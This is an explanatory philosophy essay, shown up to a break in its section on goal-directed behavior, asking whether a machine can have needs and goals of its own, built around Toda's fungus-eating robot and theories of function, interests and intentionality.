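# What would make a machine need things: goals of its own and the robot that must find food

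## A robot that must find food, and the questions it raises

The solitary fungus eater is an imaginary robot that the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda devised in 1961 to study how people plan. It mines uranium alone on a distant planet called Taros and runs on a fungus that grows wild there. If it runs out of fungus, it starves. The robot also raises a question for philosophy of mind and philosophy of biology as much as for robotics, which is whether a machine can have needs and goals of its own, or whether those it appears to have are really those of the people who built it.

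Everyday speech doesn't settle what it means for a robot to need fuel. People say that a car needs oil without supposing that the car has anything to lose, but when they say that a dog needs water, they mean that the dog will suffer and die without it. A robot that looks for its own fuel fits neither case well, because it behaves somewhat like a dog even though it was built, as a car is.

### Toda's mining robot

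The first version of Toda's paper was a 42-page departmental report, which Hokkaido University's *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* lists under August 1961. The journal *Behavioral Science* published it the next year as "The Design of a Fungus-Eater". Nakamura (2021), in *Masanao Toda in 1951*, describes Toda as a recognized pioneer of cognitive science in Japan. Pfeifer, Ishiguro and colleagues (2012), in *Robotics and Emotion*, write that he came to psychology from theoretical physics, but they date the robot's invention to the 1940s, about two decades too early.

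Toda retold the story several times, including in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, written with Hiroko Miyamae (Toda and Miyamae, 1967). In that version, the robot has a mouth, a pair of eyes that detect fungus and uranium, a computer for a brain, and a stomach that turns fungus into energy. "Even a robot has a physiological need," they write, though they quickly add that this need amounts to little. The robot has no feelings. Its only goal is to collect as much uranium as possible in its lifetime. Survival is not part of that goal, so the robot would die early if that brought in more uranium. Uranium has what they call end value, while fungus has only means value, because a robot with an empty stomach cannot mine. Someone who watched the robot hoarding food might well mistake it for a creature bent on staying alive.

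In the simplest of Toda's games, the robot walks along a chain of forks, using one unit of fuel per step. At each fork there is a probability *p* that one path has a fungus and the other a piece of uranium, and the robot can take only one of them. A fungus supplies enough fuel for *a* further steps, and uranium turns up with probability *p* on each of them. Eating a fungus therefore lets the robot collect *p* × *a* more pieces of uranium on average, but it gives up the one piece on the other path. The robot should eat if *p* × *a* is more than 1, but if *p* × *a* is less than 1, it should ignore food and mine uranium until it starves.

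Toda and Miyamae had students at Hokkaido University play the part of the robot. Every player started with 15 units, and a fungus was worth 3. In most sessions for one group of 24 students, the probability was 0.3, which makes *p* × *a* equal to 0.9, so the best strategy was to starve. The students kept eating. Toda and Miyamae thought it hard to imagine anything further from the optimum, but they did not blame the players, because anyone who starved had to sit and watch the others enjoy themselves. This social incentive makes the game poor evidence about hunger. Still, the students treated staying in the game as worth something, whereas the fungus eater's goal gives no weight to staying alive.

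Where food was more plentiful, many players seem to have settled on a threshold, taking fungus when the store dropped below about five units and uranium otherwise. Toda and Miyamae then worked out that a threshold is the best rule for a player who does not know when the game will end. This matters for the robots introduced later, which also start looking for food at a fixed level, because such a simple rule can be a good one even for a player with no interest in survival.

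Toda's purpose was psychological. He wanted to work out the best behavior for a very simple robot in a very simple world, compare it with what people do, and then gradually complicate the robot and its world until they more closely resembled human beings and their surroundings. He had no reason to ask whether the need for fungus was the robot's own, and his description leaves the matter open. It is also unclear whose goal the uranium serves. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, complains that Toda never quite explains what the ore is worth to the robot. In the instructions to human players, the ore earns the player a reward, while in the story of the solitary robot, Toda simply assigns it a value.

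### What Pfeifer made of it

In the 1990s Rolf Pfeifer, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Zurich, brought the fungus eater from psychology into robotics. Pfeifer (1994), in *The “Fungus Eater Approach” to Emotion*, argued that the study of human emotion had produced almost no agreement and that experiments with autonomous robots, the "New Fungus Eaters", might do better. By Wawerla's account, one of these machines learned to avoid obstacles and reach a goal but could not keep itself supplied with energy. Pfeifer remarked that it had no need to eat fungus, and that "there is no need for it to do anything". So he simulated another that did have to feed. It compared its energy level with its recent rate of collecting ore, then sought food if its energy was lower and ore if the rate was lower. It also had an owner who would dismiss it if it collected ore too slowly.

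Pfeifer's remark assumes that once a robot has to find its own fuel, there *is* a need for it to do something, and that the need is the robot's. That may be right, but the threat of dismissal was in the simulation for the owner's sake, and someone could say the same of the fuel.

Pfeifer's later advice to robot builders rests on the same assumption. Wawerla quotes him as saying that an autonomous agent must have some means of judging what is good for it, which assumes that some things are good for it. Pfeifer and Christian Scheier used "Fungus Eaters" as a nickname for what they call complete agents in the chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999). A complete agent is autonomous (nobody steers it from outside), self-sufficient (it keeps up its own energy supply), embodied (it has a physical body) and situated (it learns about the world only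 through its own sensors). They credit Toda with the idea that psychologists would learn more from studying whole creatures, however simple, than from studying memory or perception in isolation, but add in a footnote that Toda might not agree with this reading.

Pfeifer and Scheier propose that an agent is self-sufficient if it can avoid deficits from which it cannot recover. Their example is a robot that collects soda cans in an office and stays at its charging station so long that more cans pile up than it can ever clear. By their definition, the robot is not self-sufficient, even though its battery is full. A flat battery and a littered office are both bad outcomes, but the litter is bad for the people who work there. The definition treats the two deficits alike, which is sensible for an engineer but doesn't help distinguish the robot's needs from its employer's. Pfeifer and Scheier do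 see part of this difficulty. They point out that a "task" is something an observer reads into behavior, and that animals do not have tasks.

### A family of hungry machines

Writers use several related thought experiments about a robot that must find food, and none is standard. *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016), a set of lectures on the physics of intelligence, contrasts an ordinary computer, which is a tool like a shovel or a bulldozer, with an "Autonomous Turing Machine" that decides for itself what it needs. The lectures compare this machine to a robot on unknown ground where fuel is buried. The robot must consume fuel to survive, so it has to find deposits, which requires learning how they tend to be distributed, and all of this burns fuel.

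Other examples in this family are meant to give the opposite impression. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reuses Nasuto and Bishop's "zombie mouse", which looks for food and flees from predators exactly as a real mouse does but has no inner life. It concludes that acting as if one cared is not enough, and that a creature with a mind must have something at stake. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) cites the automatic houses in Ray Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles*, which go on making breakfast and washing dishes after a nuclear war has wiped out the civilization they served. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose job is to keep a hibernating human alive.

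These stories are hard to use as tests because they change several things at once. The zombie mouse lacks experience, and it may also lack a body that maintains itself. Bradbury's houses have lost their owners, and they were never looking after themselves. A reader may react strongly to any of these stories without being able to say which feature caused the reaction.

### Three robots

The three robots that follow are invented so that they behave alike and differ only in what the fungus does. Each has a reserve of at most 100 units, which loses 1 unit every step and gains 20 with every meal. When the reserve is below 30, a "low" signal comes on, and the robot drops whatever else it is doing and heads for the nearest fungus.

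The limit of 100 units means the robot must keep deciding when to look for food. Toda's robot could store any amount of fungus, and Wawerla objects that such a robot might gather all the fungus first and then spend the rest of its time mining, which leaves it one decision in its whole life. With the limit, a robot that starts full gets its "low" signal after 71 steps, with 29 units left, so it has 29 steps to reach food. One meal at that point brings it to 49 units and switches the signal off, but the signal comes on again twenty steps later. Over the long run, the robot has to find one fungus for every twenty steps.

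The *battery robot* burns fungus for power. When its power runs out, it stops, but nothing in it spoils. If someone put fungus in its hopper a century later, it would walk away undamaged.

The joints, casing and circuits of the *self-rebuilding robot* decay constantly, and it uses fungus to make replacements. When it runs out of fungus, the repairs stop and the robot falls apart. Giving it more fungus after that would not restore it.

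The *collector robot* has a permanent power supply and gathers fungus for a museum. Its "reserve" is only a number in memory that its engineers programmed to fall by 1 with every step and rise by 20 with every specimen. When the number reaches zero, nothing happens to the robot, though the museum may lack specimens to display.

As long as all three keep finding fungus, someone watching from a distance could not tell them apart, because they follow the same routes, turn back at the same moment and go around the same boulders. If the self-rebuilding robot needs fungus in its own right and the collector robot does not, the difference is not in how they search.

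### Needing, wanting, having a goal and having a function

To *need* something is to require it for some end. The games on Taros illustrate this. *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* (Nakahara and Toda, 1964) defines the robot's "F-need" as the number of fungi it must still eat to last until the final day. This is the number of steps remaining minus the fuel in store, divided by the fuel value of a meal and rounded up. If a battery robot has 100 steps to go and 40 units in reserve, and each meal provides 20 units, it needs (100 − 40) / 20 = 3 meals. This number can be calculated only because somebody has fixed the end, which here is to last 100 more steps. If the robot had to last only 40 steps, it would need no meals.

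Needs in general have this shape, including human ones. The battery robot certainly needs fungus to walk 100 steps, so the interesting dispute is over which ends make a need the thing's own. A natural answer is that the end must be the good of the thing itself. A thing has a *good of its own* if something can benefit or harm it regardless of anyone else's interests. Dehydration is bad for a dog whether or not anyone owns it, while rust is bad for a car only in the sense that it is bad for the driver.

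*Wanting* is a state of mind, and wanting and needing can each occur without the other. A sailor with scurvy in 1600 needed vitamin C but had no idea it existed. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, observe that a person can want a two-ton diamond, which no one needs and which does not exist.

A *goal* is an end toward which a thing's behavior tends. Behavior is goal-directed here if it keeps reaching the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. A homing missile qualifies because it corrects its course, but a ball rolling into a valley does not, because it stops at the first ledge that holds it. Goal-directedness is *intrinsic* only if the end belongs to the system itself, and the missile's end presumably belongs to whoever fired it.

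A *function* is what a part or trait is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Philosophers have two main accounts of function in living things. On the first, a function is a *selected effect*, so hearts are for pumping because natural selection preserved past hearts for their pumping. On the second, a function is *organizational*, so the heart is for pumping because pumping now helps maintain the body that maintains the heart. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* takes the organizational view and recommends removing a component and observing what happens to the whole. Bacteria have membrane channels that respond to mechanical tension, and the function of these channels is to help the cell survive a large, sudden osmotic shock. No outside agent assigned the channels that function, whereas an outside agent usually assigns the functions of a machine's parts.

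John Searle argues in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a thing can have functions without having goals. Green plants turn their leaves toward the sun, which helps them survive. But Searle says the plant does not turn *in order to* survive, since it turns anyway and tends to survive as a result. He evidently reserves "in order to" for creatures that have some end in mind. A plant does rather well on the looser behavioral test, based on how a thing responds to disturbances, because it bends back toward the light after somebody moves its pot.

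### States that are about something

Fear of snakes is about snakes, and a map of Paris is about Paris. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it covers far more than intentions in the ordinary sense. Dennett and Haugeland note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A state's *content* is what the state is about, and it determines what would make a belief correct or a desire satisfied.

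Aboutness is an odd relation because it can hold between a person and something that does not exist. Children have beliefs about Santa Claus, although they could never sit next to him. Aboutness also depends on how the thing is described. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a man who hopes his sister will marry Jones, not knowing that Jones is the Mad Strangler. He does not, in the obvious sense, hope she will marry the Mad Strangler.

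Both oddities arise when the robots look for fungus. Suppose the battery robot's gauge sticks and the "low" signal comes on with 80 units in reserve. An engineer would call this a false alarm, but it is unclear what the signal is false about. It might be about the reserve, fungus, or the danger of stopping. It might also be about nothing, in which case "false alarm" only means that the part is broken. The same fungus is also fuel for the battery robot, building material for the self-rebuilding robot, and a specimen for the collector robot. If their signals are about the fungus at all, the robots' behavior doesn't show whether the signals represent it as fuel, building material, or a specimen, because all three robots behave identically.

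Searle offers a way to sort such cases, using three sentences about thirst. In the first, a man who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty. If he is telling the truth, he has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink, and this desire is really about drinking. Searle calls this *intrinsic* intentionality (other writers say *original*). In the second, the man says that his lawn is thirsty because no one has watered it for a week. This is a figure of speech, which he uses because the lawn is in a condition in which *he* would be thirsty. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality and stresses that it is not a kind of intentionality. In the third, the man says that the French sentence *j'ai grand soif* means "I am very thirsty". This is literally true, but Searle calls the French sentence's intentionality *derived* because it has its meaning only through French speakers' use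 of it.

If a panel on the battery robot lit up with the words "fuel low", their intentionality would clearly be derived, since engineers chose them. A visitor who called the robot hungry would, in Searle's view, be speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a lawn thirsty. It is harder to say whether a signal like the one inside the robot that sends it to look for food could ever have intentionality of its own, as a thirsty man's thirst does. Searle does not rule this out for machines, but he requires a conscious machine to duplicate the relevant causal powers of the brain, which he allows some other chemistry might do.

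Some doubt that there is a real distinction between intrinsic and as-if aboutness. Searle replies that without one, everything in the universe would have a mind, since even a dropped stone falls as if it wanted to reach the center of the earth. This reply works against someone who counts every as-if description as the real thing, but it is weaker against someone who first requires goal-directed behavior, because a stone that lands on a ledge does not look for a way around. Dennett and Haugeland go further and say the most promising approach is to treat beliefs and desires as representations in the brain while denying that their aboutness is original in any special sense. On that view, even the thirsty man lacks the intrinsic aboutness Searle describes, so a robot's lack of it is no objection to the robot.

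One more thing about the lawn. It is not thirsty, but it does need water, and without water the grass will die. So a need does not have to wait for a mind, or for any state that is about the need, and a thing may fail Searle's test completely and still have something to lose. That is a reason to take the questions about a machine one at a time and in this order:

1. Does the machine itself need anything, or do only its owners and users need something from it?
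2. Does its behavior aim at what it needs, so that it gets there from different starting points and in spite of obstacles?
3. Is any of its internal states about the need, and what would make that state mistaken?
4. Is the aim the machine's own, or does it belong to the designer?
5. Must the machine be able to perish, as the self-rebuilding robot can, or is it enough that it can stop?

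## Does the machine itself need anything?

A claim of need has the form "X needs Y for some end Z", though people usually leave Z to be understood from context. *The Necessity of 'Need'* (Shaw 2023) sets out a common way to make this exact. All the futures that are possible, given the present circumstances and the laws of nature, are ranked by an ideal taken from the conversation. X needs Y if X gets Y in every top-ranked future. The battery robot needs three meals to last another 100 steps because it eats at least three in every future in which it lasts that long. If a conservationist ranks the same futures by how much wild fungus survives, then by the same definition the robot needs to starve, because it starves in all the top-ranked futures.

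Shaw's work helps explain why that last claim sounds odd. An evil king who has ordered Tom's execution can truly say, "Tom needs to be executed," but it is false that Tom *has a need* to be executed. Similarly, a noise may need to stay below 80 decibels without having any needs. Shaw proposes that when we say a thing has a need, we typically rank the possible futures by that thing's own welfare, whereas when we say only that it "needs" something, we can rank them by anyone's ideal. So the battery robot certainly needs fungus, but whether it has a need for fungus is disputed, and the answer depends on whether the robot has a welfare at all.

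### What a car needs oil for

In her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that saying an organism needs a certain environment means that the organism "won't flourish unless it has it" (quoted in McLeod 2011, *Knowledge of Need*), not that anyone wants it to have that environment. A gardener who hates weeds still knows that they need water. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn’t Care About (Yet)*, notes that weed killer is useful to us because it is bad for weeds.

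David Wiggins built on Anscombe's remark by distinguishing *instrumental* needs, which depend on somebody's goal, from *absolute* needs, which harm whoever has them if they go unmet. McLeod's examples are a would-be musician's need to practice, which vanishes if the musician gives up music, and a plant's need for sunlight, which depends on no one's goals. Wiggins thought that the word "need" has two senses here. Shaw reports that this idea is now unpopular and most prefer a single sense that can be combined with different ideals. Even with a single sense, the two kinds of need still differ in their ends. In *To Have a Need*, Colton adds that we need whatever reduces danger, which would cover a robot that has enough fuel for today but no food in sight.

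McLeod distinguishes standing needs from pressing ones. Someone who has just woken from a good night's sleep still needs sleep, though not now, and the battery robot with a full reserve needs fungus in the same way. McLeod also points out that a need isn't a feeling. Thirst is at most a symptom of needing water, since a medicine can make someone thirsty who doesn't need water, and trees need water without feeling anything. So a machine's lack of feeling doesn't by itself show that it lacks needs. It might still show that nothing can harm the machine, in which case the machine would have no absolute needs.

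Now take a car that is low on oil. What is the oil for? There are at least four candidates for Z:

- **The owner's purpose.** The owner wants to drive to work next week. If the owner decides to scrap the car instead, it no longer needs oil for this end.
- **The design function.** Engineers designed the car to carry people. It needs oil for that even on its way to the scrapyard.
- **Continued existence.** A car in a museum can last for decades with an empty sump, and dry air will do more for it than oil.
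- **The car's own good,** if it has one.

The need would be the car's own only if it served the car's own good. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, describes a consensus among philosophers of well-being that an engine has no such good. When we say that regular oil changes are good for an engine, we mean that they keep it fit for the work people designed it to do. Continued existence by itself doesn't show that a thing has its own good either. A rock needs to avoid hammers to stay in one piece, but breaking it does the rock no harm. Anyone who thinks that a machine has needs of its own therefore has to show that one of the other ends on the list is also the machine's good. Some philosophers have tried to show this for the design function, and others for continued existence.

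### From functions to interests

The argument comes from environmental ethics. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing counts morally, wanted to show that trees and fungi have interests although they presumably feel nothing. (To have an interest here means only that things can be good or bad for you. It does not require taking an interest in anything.) Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, reconstructs their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

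1. The parts of a tree have functions. Its roots, for instance, are for absorbing water.
2. If the parts have functions, there is something they ought to be doing, and the tree has ends that they serve.
3. If a thing has an end, it benefits from reaching that end.
4. So the tree has a good of its own, and water is good for it whatever anyone else wants.

The most developed version is John Basl's, partly written with Ronald Sandler. Basl uses selected effects to get from functions to ends. A heart is for pumping, not thumping, because only the pumping explains why hearts exist today. Basl says that an organism has an end if selection favored that end among its ancestors, and that something is good for the organism if it promotes one of its ends. What is good for a tree is then a fact that doesn't depend on human tastes. Basl also finds it intuitive that a thing benefits from reaching its own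 ends.

This reasoning isn't limited to living things. Engineers put an oil pump in a car because it circulates oil, and if selection creates ends, deliberate choice would seem to create them at least as well as natural selection does. The biocentrist Gary Varner tried to exclude machines by counting only natural selection. But synthetic biologists can now design organisms, and under Varner's rule trampling an evolved plant would harm it, while trampling an exact synthetic copy would not. Basl and Sandler instead include machines, holding that thermostats, cars and pencil sharpeners all have a good of their own.

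They soften this by denying that such a good has any moral weight. Basl asks us to imagine the last woman on Earth deciding whether to smash her remaining appliances, and expects us to agree that she has no duty to spare them. Dunnington, in a review of Basl's *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), sums up the position as the view that corkscrews and computers have a welfare but no direct moral status. Moosavi objects that the thought experiment works equally well if appliances have no interests at all. That seems right, but a machine could have needs of its own without anybody being obliged to meet them, so we can leave aside the dispute about duties here.

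Basl's account implies that all three robots need fungus, because engineers chose the fuel converter, the repair system and the specimen counter for what each does. The collector robot's end is to fill the museum's cases, so on this account it is worse off if it fails, even though nothing has happened to it. The account has a stranger implication for Toda's mining robot, whose only end is to collect uranium. Where food is scarce enough, it does best by starving, so starving would be good for it.

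McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, raises this kind of objection. ("Etiological" means concerned with causes or origins.) She imagines designing a car that explodes when she pushes a button. The button's purpose is to cause the explosion, yet if anything is bad for a car, exploding is. She also describes a plant whose leaf pores evolved to release a lot of moisture, which kept its ancestors cool in a warm, wet climate. If the climate turns cool and dry, pores that still perform this function may kill the plant.

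Basl replies to the plant case that ends are nested. The pores are for releasing a lot of moisture, but also for releasing the right amount for the surroundings and for helping the plant survive and reproduce. McShane answers that a helpful mutation still could not be good for a plant, because no ancestor had it. This seems to overlook Basl's definition, which counts anything that promotes one of the plant's ends as good for it, however new. Her other objection is stronger, which is that selection can favor a plant that puts all its resources into its seeds in a drought and dies, though this looks like a sacrifice of the plant's own good. Nesting also doesn't help with machines built to destroy themselves, because a bomb has no higher end than exploding, so exploding would have to be good for it.

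Accounts of function that don't rely on history also have problems. Robert Cummins identified a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of a larger system, but he allowed any larger system to count. McShane points out that a tree's water-carrying tissue then has one function in the tree and another in the economy, where it makes woodworkers rich. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter defined function by future effects, counting as a function whatever raises an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. This solves the problem of the changed climate but not the problem of the plant that dies for its seeds.

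### Bedau's stick and clay crystals

Mark Bedau's examples question the step from functions to ends. They target the family of theories that began with Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. In one example, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there, so the case meets both of Wright's conditions. But nobody would say that the stick is there *in order to* create a backwash, or that it would suffer a loss if it came free.

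A defender of selected effects can reply that the stick has no ancestors and no rivals, so nothing selected it. Bedau's example of clay crystals is meant to answer this reply. These crystals can replicate, and Bedau argues that a population of them can meet the conditions for natural selection. In that case, some feature of today's crystals is there because it helped earlier crystals multiply. It still seems wrong to say that the crystals have ends, let alone that a crystal benefits when it grows.

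Someone who accepts that thermostats have a good of their own can accept the same of crystals without contradiction. But "good for" would then mean little more than "of the kind that selection favored", and someone who asks whether a robot has something to lose is asking about more than that.

### Things that keep themselves going

On the organizational account, which Mossio, Saborido and Moreno set out in 2009, a part has a function if it now helps to maintain the system that maintains it, regardless of its history. The parts of a flower assembled by chance this morning would have functions on this account, but on the selected-effect account they would have none until the flower had a history.

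Sune Holm turns this into an account of interests. A self-maintaining system, in his sense, acts on its surroundings to maintain some of the conditions it needs to exist. Whatever helps it do this is good for it, and whatever interferes is bad for it. Holm is trying to make continued existence the system's own good. His account avoids the trouble with rocks because a rock, like an ordinary car, does nothing to keep itself in existence.

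Flames, however, do help to sustain themselves. The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporizes the wax and draws in fresh air, and the flame needs both fuel and air to burn. A hurricane's winds pick up heat and moisture from a warm sea, which in turn drive the winds. Holm admits that both would have interests on his account. He accepts this result and says, much as Basl does, that interests need not matter morally.

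Mossio and colleagues have tried to improve on this by adding conditions. One is closure, a circular dependence in which the system's large-scale structure and small-scale processes maintain each other. Another is differentiation, which requires the system to produce distinct structures in different places, each making its own contribution. Differentiation would probably exclude Bedau's stick, which has one structure and one effect, and might exclude the flame. Moosavi cites a counterexample by Justin Garson that is harder to dismiss. In panic disorder, an attack makes the sufferer worry about the next one and watch for bodily signs of it, and the worry makes another attack more likely. The sufferer also avoids the places where attacks happened, so never learns that they are harmless. These habits each help the disorder persist in a different way, but no one concludes that their function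 is to preserve it, or that therapy is bad for the disorder.

McShane asks the more basic question of why the ability to maintain oneself should decide whether one can suffer harm. We think people who depend on others for money can still suffer economic harm, and ethicists usually hold that complete dependence makes a person's interests stronger. Her comparison is a little loose, because even a person who relies on others for every meal still digests the food. But she is right that Holm needs to justify the distinction, which implies that a broken joint harms a robot that repairs its own joints but merely damages one that a technician repairs.

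Bruckner argues that a thing has a good of its own if it is *autopoietic* (self-producing), meaning that it sustains, maintains and renews itself in a way that adapts to its surroundings. He starts with the clear cases and looks for what explains them. Humans and deer both have a welfare, and both spend their lives keeping themselves going, largely by processes they know nothing about, such as healing and digestion. Plants keep themselves going too. Beans in a windy place grow thicker stems, and a Venus flytrap closes only if something trips two of its triggers within 20 seconds, so it wastes less energy on false alarms. Bruckner thinks some things matter to a plant and others don't because it responds selectively. An engine consumes fuel, and a thermostat works toward one fixed end, but neither does anything to renew itself.

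He then describes a machine that passes, a self-driving car of the near future called "Tessler" that drives to a charger when its battery runs low and plugs itself in. It changes its own brake fluid, adjusts its tire pressure to the forecast and calls a tow truck when it breaks down. Bruckner concludes that Tessler would have a good of its own even if it felt nothing. To those who think Tessler's good is really ours, he replies that if all humans died and left thousands of Tesslers behind, driving off a cliff would still be bad for them.

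This reply doesn't show enough, because rust would also go on ruining the ordinary cars that people left behind, and Bruckner denies that ordinary cars have a good. The argument must therefore rest on the fact that the Tesslers look after themselves. That case is weaker than it looks, because the Tesslers renew their fluids and charge but depend on a service station for every worn part. If driving to the garage counts as self-production, it is hard to see why a car with a warning light and a conscientious owner falls so far short. The self-rebuilding robot, which turns fungus into new joints and circuits, is a much better example of what Bruckner has in mind.

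### Good for whom?

Moosavi thinks both kinds of theory fail for the same reason. They start with facts about causes, a history of selection in one case and a feedback loop in the other, and move from these to the claim that something is good for someone. But if an effect caused a thing to exist, or keeps it in existence, it doesn't follow that the effect is good for the thing or for anybody else. That would follow only if the thing's existence were already good.

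She adds that a thing can have an end without benefiting when that end is achieved. My eyes are for seeing, but I am the one who benefits when they see. An exercise routine is meant to make someone fitter, and the routine gains nothing when it works. So even if a car's parts do have ends, we still have to ask who benefits when they achieve them.

Her own proposal reverses the order of explanation. Following Bedau and Peter McLaughlin, she holds that we cannot call an effect a function at all without assuming that it does some good to a beneficiary. Hearts thump as well as pump, and we count only the pumping as a function because only the pumping serves the animal. A car makes noise and pollutes the air as well as carrying people, and we count only the carrying because it serves us. To find whose good is at stake, then, look for the beneficiary. With a car it is outside the machine. With a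 wild tree, some of the functions do not depend on benefits to anyone else, so the beneficiary must be the tree. A Merino sheep has both kinds. Its long wool serves the people who bred it, while its heart and legs would have functions whether or not anyone wanted wool. (Whether an end can be a machine's own if a designer put it there is a further matter, taken up later.)

Critics may say that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Moosavi replies that philosophers of biology defend the value-based view of functions for reasons that have nothing to do with whether trees have interests. That is a fair answer, but she acknowledges that the view is contested and that her argument depends on it. The argument also shows only what we are committed to once we say that something has functions. It cannot independently establish which things have interests. Suppose the self-rebuilding robot's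 owners disappear and it goes on replacing its joints. One observer says that the repair system still has a function and that the robot must be the beneficiary. Another says that the system lost its function when the owners left, and that only causes and effects remain. We cannot use Moosavi's argument to decide which of them is right.

A simpler way to secure a beneficiary is to require that it can feel. According to Bruckner, the default view in the philosophy of well-being is that nothing can be good or bad for a thing unless it is sentient, meaning capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience. Peter Railton wrote that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that someone's good could leave that person entirely cold. On this view, grass needs water to live but does not benefit from living. McShane takes no side, but observes that our sense that plants have interests might be a quirk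 of human psychology, like our habit of seeing intentions in chance events. Basl believes that things without feeling can have interests, but holds that psychological interests require more than feeling. A being that registered pain as a bare sensation, and had no attitude to it either way, would have no interest in avoiding it.

Bruckner rests his case against the sentience view chiefly on plants. He says that insisting on feeling, after seeing how plants look after themselves, begs the question. Replying to a further objection, he argues that people who feel nothing now still have a welfare, including someone in a coma and someone born with a disorder that rules out feeling for life. Defenders can extend the sentience view to those who once felt, will feel, or would have felt had they developed normally. But then, Bruckner says, these people have self-production in common rather than actual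 feeling. The coma is his weaker example, because a defender can say that what happens during it is bad for the person who was awake before or may wake later. The person who never feels anything is a real difficulty for the sentience view. Some will deny that such a life can go well or badly for the person living it, which is an uncomfortable position but not an absurd one.

### The verdicts compared

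None of these philosophers discusses the three robots, so the verdicts on them below come from applying each theory's definition. The engineered bacterium is one that biologists designed and built from scratch. In each case the question is whether the thing has a good of its own that its oil, fuel or food could serve.

| | Selected effects (Basl) | Self-maintenance (Holm) | Self-production (Bruckner) | Beneficiary first (Moosavi) | Sentience |
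|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Flame | No | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Engineered bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Battery robot | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Only if it feels |
| Self-rebuilding robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only if it feels |
| Collector robot | Yes | No | No | No | Only if it feels |

Under Bruckner's theory, a machine that doesn't produce itself might still have a good of its own, because he proposes that self-production is enough for having a good and doesn't claim that it is required. The flame probably fails his test because it hardly adapts, although it keeps itself going. Under the sentience view, even a robot that felt something would need fungus for its own good only if the fungus affected how its life felt.

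Selected effects are the least helpful guide for judging a machine. They support the case for needs equally in all three robots, and for the same reason that they support it in a corkscrew. Holm and Bruckner do separate the self-rebuilding robot from the collector robot, as most people probably would. Moosavi's challenge to them still stands, because neither has shown why keeping itself going should be good for the thing that does it. The case that the self-rebuilding robot needs things is therefore about as strong as the case for an engineered bacterium, and anyone who accepts one and rejects the other should explain why.

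The battery robot is harder to classify. Holm's definition concerns the conditions a system requires to exist, and a battery robot that runs out of fungus stops running but still exists as an intact machine. If the robot is the physical machine, it doesn't maintain itself by eating, any more than a car does by burning gasoline. But if the robot is the running process, like a flame, then it does maintain itself, and it ends whenever the hopper is empty.

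## Does its behavior aim at what it needs?

A battery robot with a broken camera still needs fungus but no longer does anything to get it. So a machine can need something without aiming at it. It seems we could tell whether a machine aims at what it needs by watching where it goes. Engineers, biologists and philosophers have been trying since the 1940s to say exactly what to watch for.

### Feedback

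During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward some final condition, such as hitting a target. They focus mostly on purposeful behavior under *negative feedback*, in which an object uses signals from the goal to correct its behavior according to how far off it still is.

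Rosenblueth and colleagues call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning only that steering toward a goal is part of how it works. A clock doesn't qualify, because its hands aren't moving toward any final condition. Neither does a gun, because someone can fire it at random, so hitting a target isn't part of how it works. The definition leaves open whether the goal belongs to the torpedo itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas later complained that such machines serve a purpose without having one.

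A machine can be purposeful by this definition and still miss its target. If it corrects its course too strongly, it swings past the target, then swings back even further. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient tries to drink a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

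Each of the three fungus-seeking robots has two feedback loops. One steers it, so that if it drifts to the left of a fungus, it turns right. The other controls its reserve by starting a search when the reserve is low and ending it after a meal. This second loop makes the robot look hungry rather than just attracted to fungus. The collector robot's second loop runs through a number in memory, but it works the same way, so by the 1943 definition all three robots are equally purposeful.

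### The ball in the bowl

The working definition of goal-directed behavior goes back to Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Nagel used the term *plasticity* for reaching a goal from different starting points and *persistence* for reaching it despite disturbances. His example was the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90 percent.

A ball rolling into a valley fails this test if a ledge stops it on the way, but a ball in a smooth bowl passes, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim you release it, even if you flick it sideways as it rolls. Nagel did not want to count the ball as goal-directed, so he added that the corrections must come from an independent mechanism, such as the speed governor on an engine, not simply from a law of physics. The biologist Daniel McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, answers that a speed governor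 also obeys the laws of physics, and that no principle separates the two cases.

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) thinks the ball is one of three problems for any definition of goals based on behavior. Such a definition must also pick out a single goal, and it must allow for goals that a creature never reaches or that no longer exist, as when a salmon swims for a home stream that has dried up. Okasha thinks the basic problem is that the same behavior fits many goals. When the battery robot reaches a fungus, it also raises its reserve, switches off its "low" signal and arrives at a damp patch of ground, and any of these could have been its goal.

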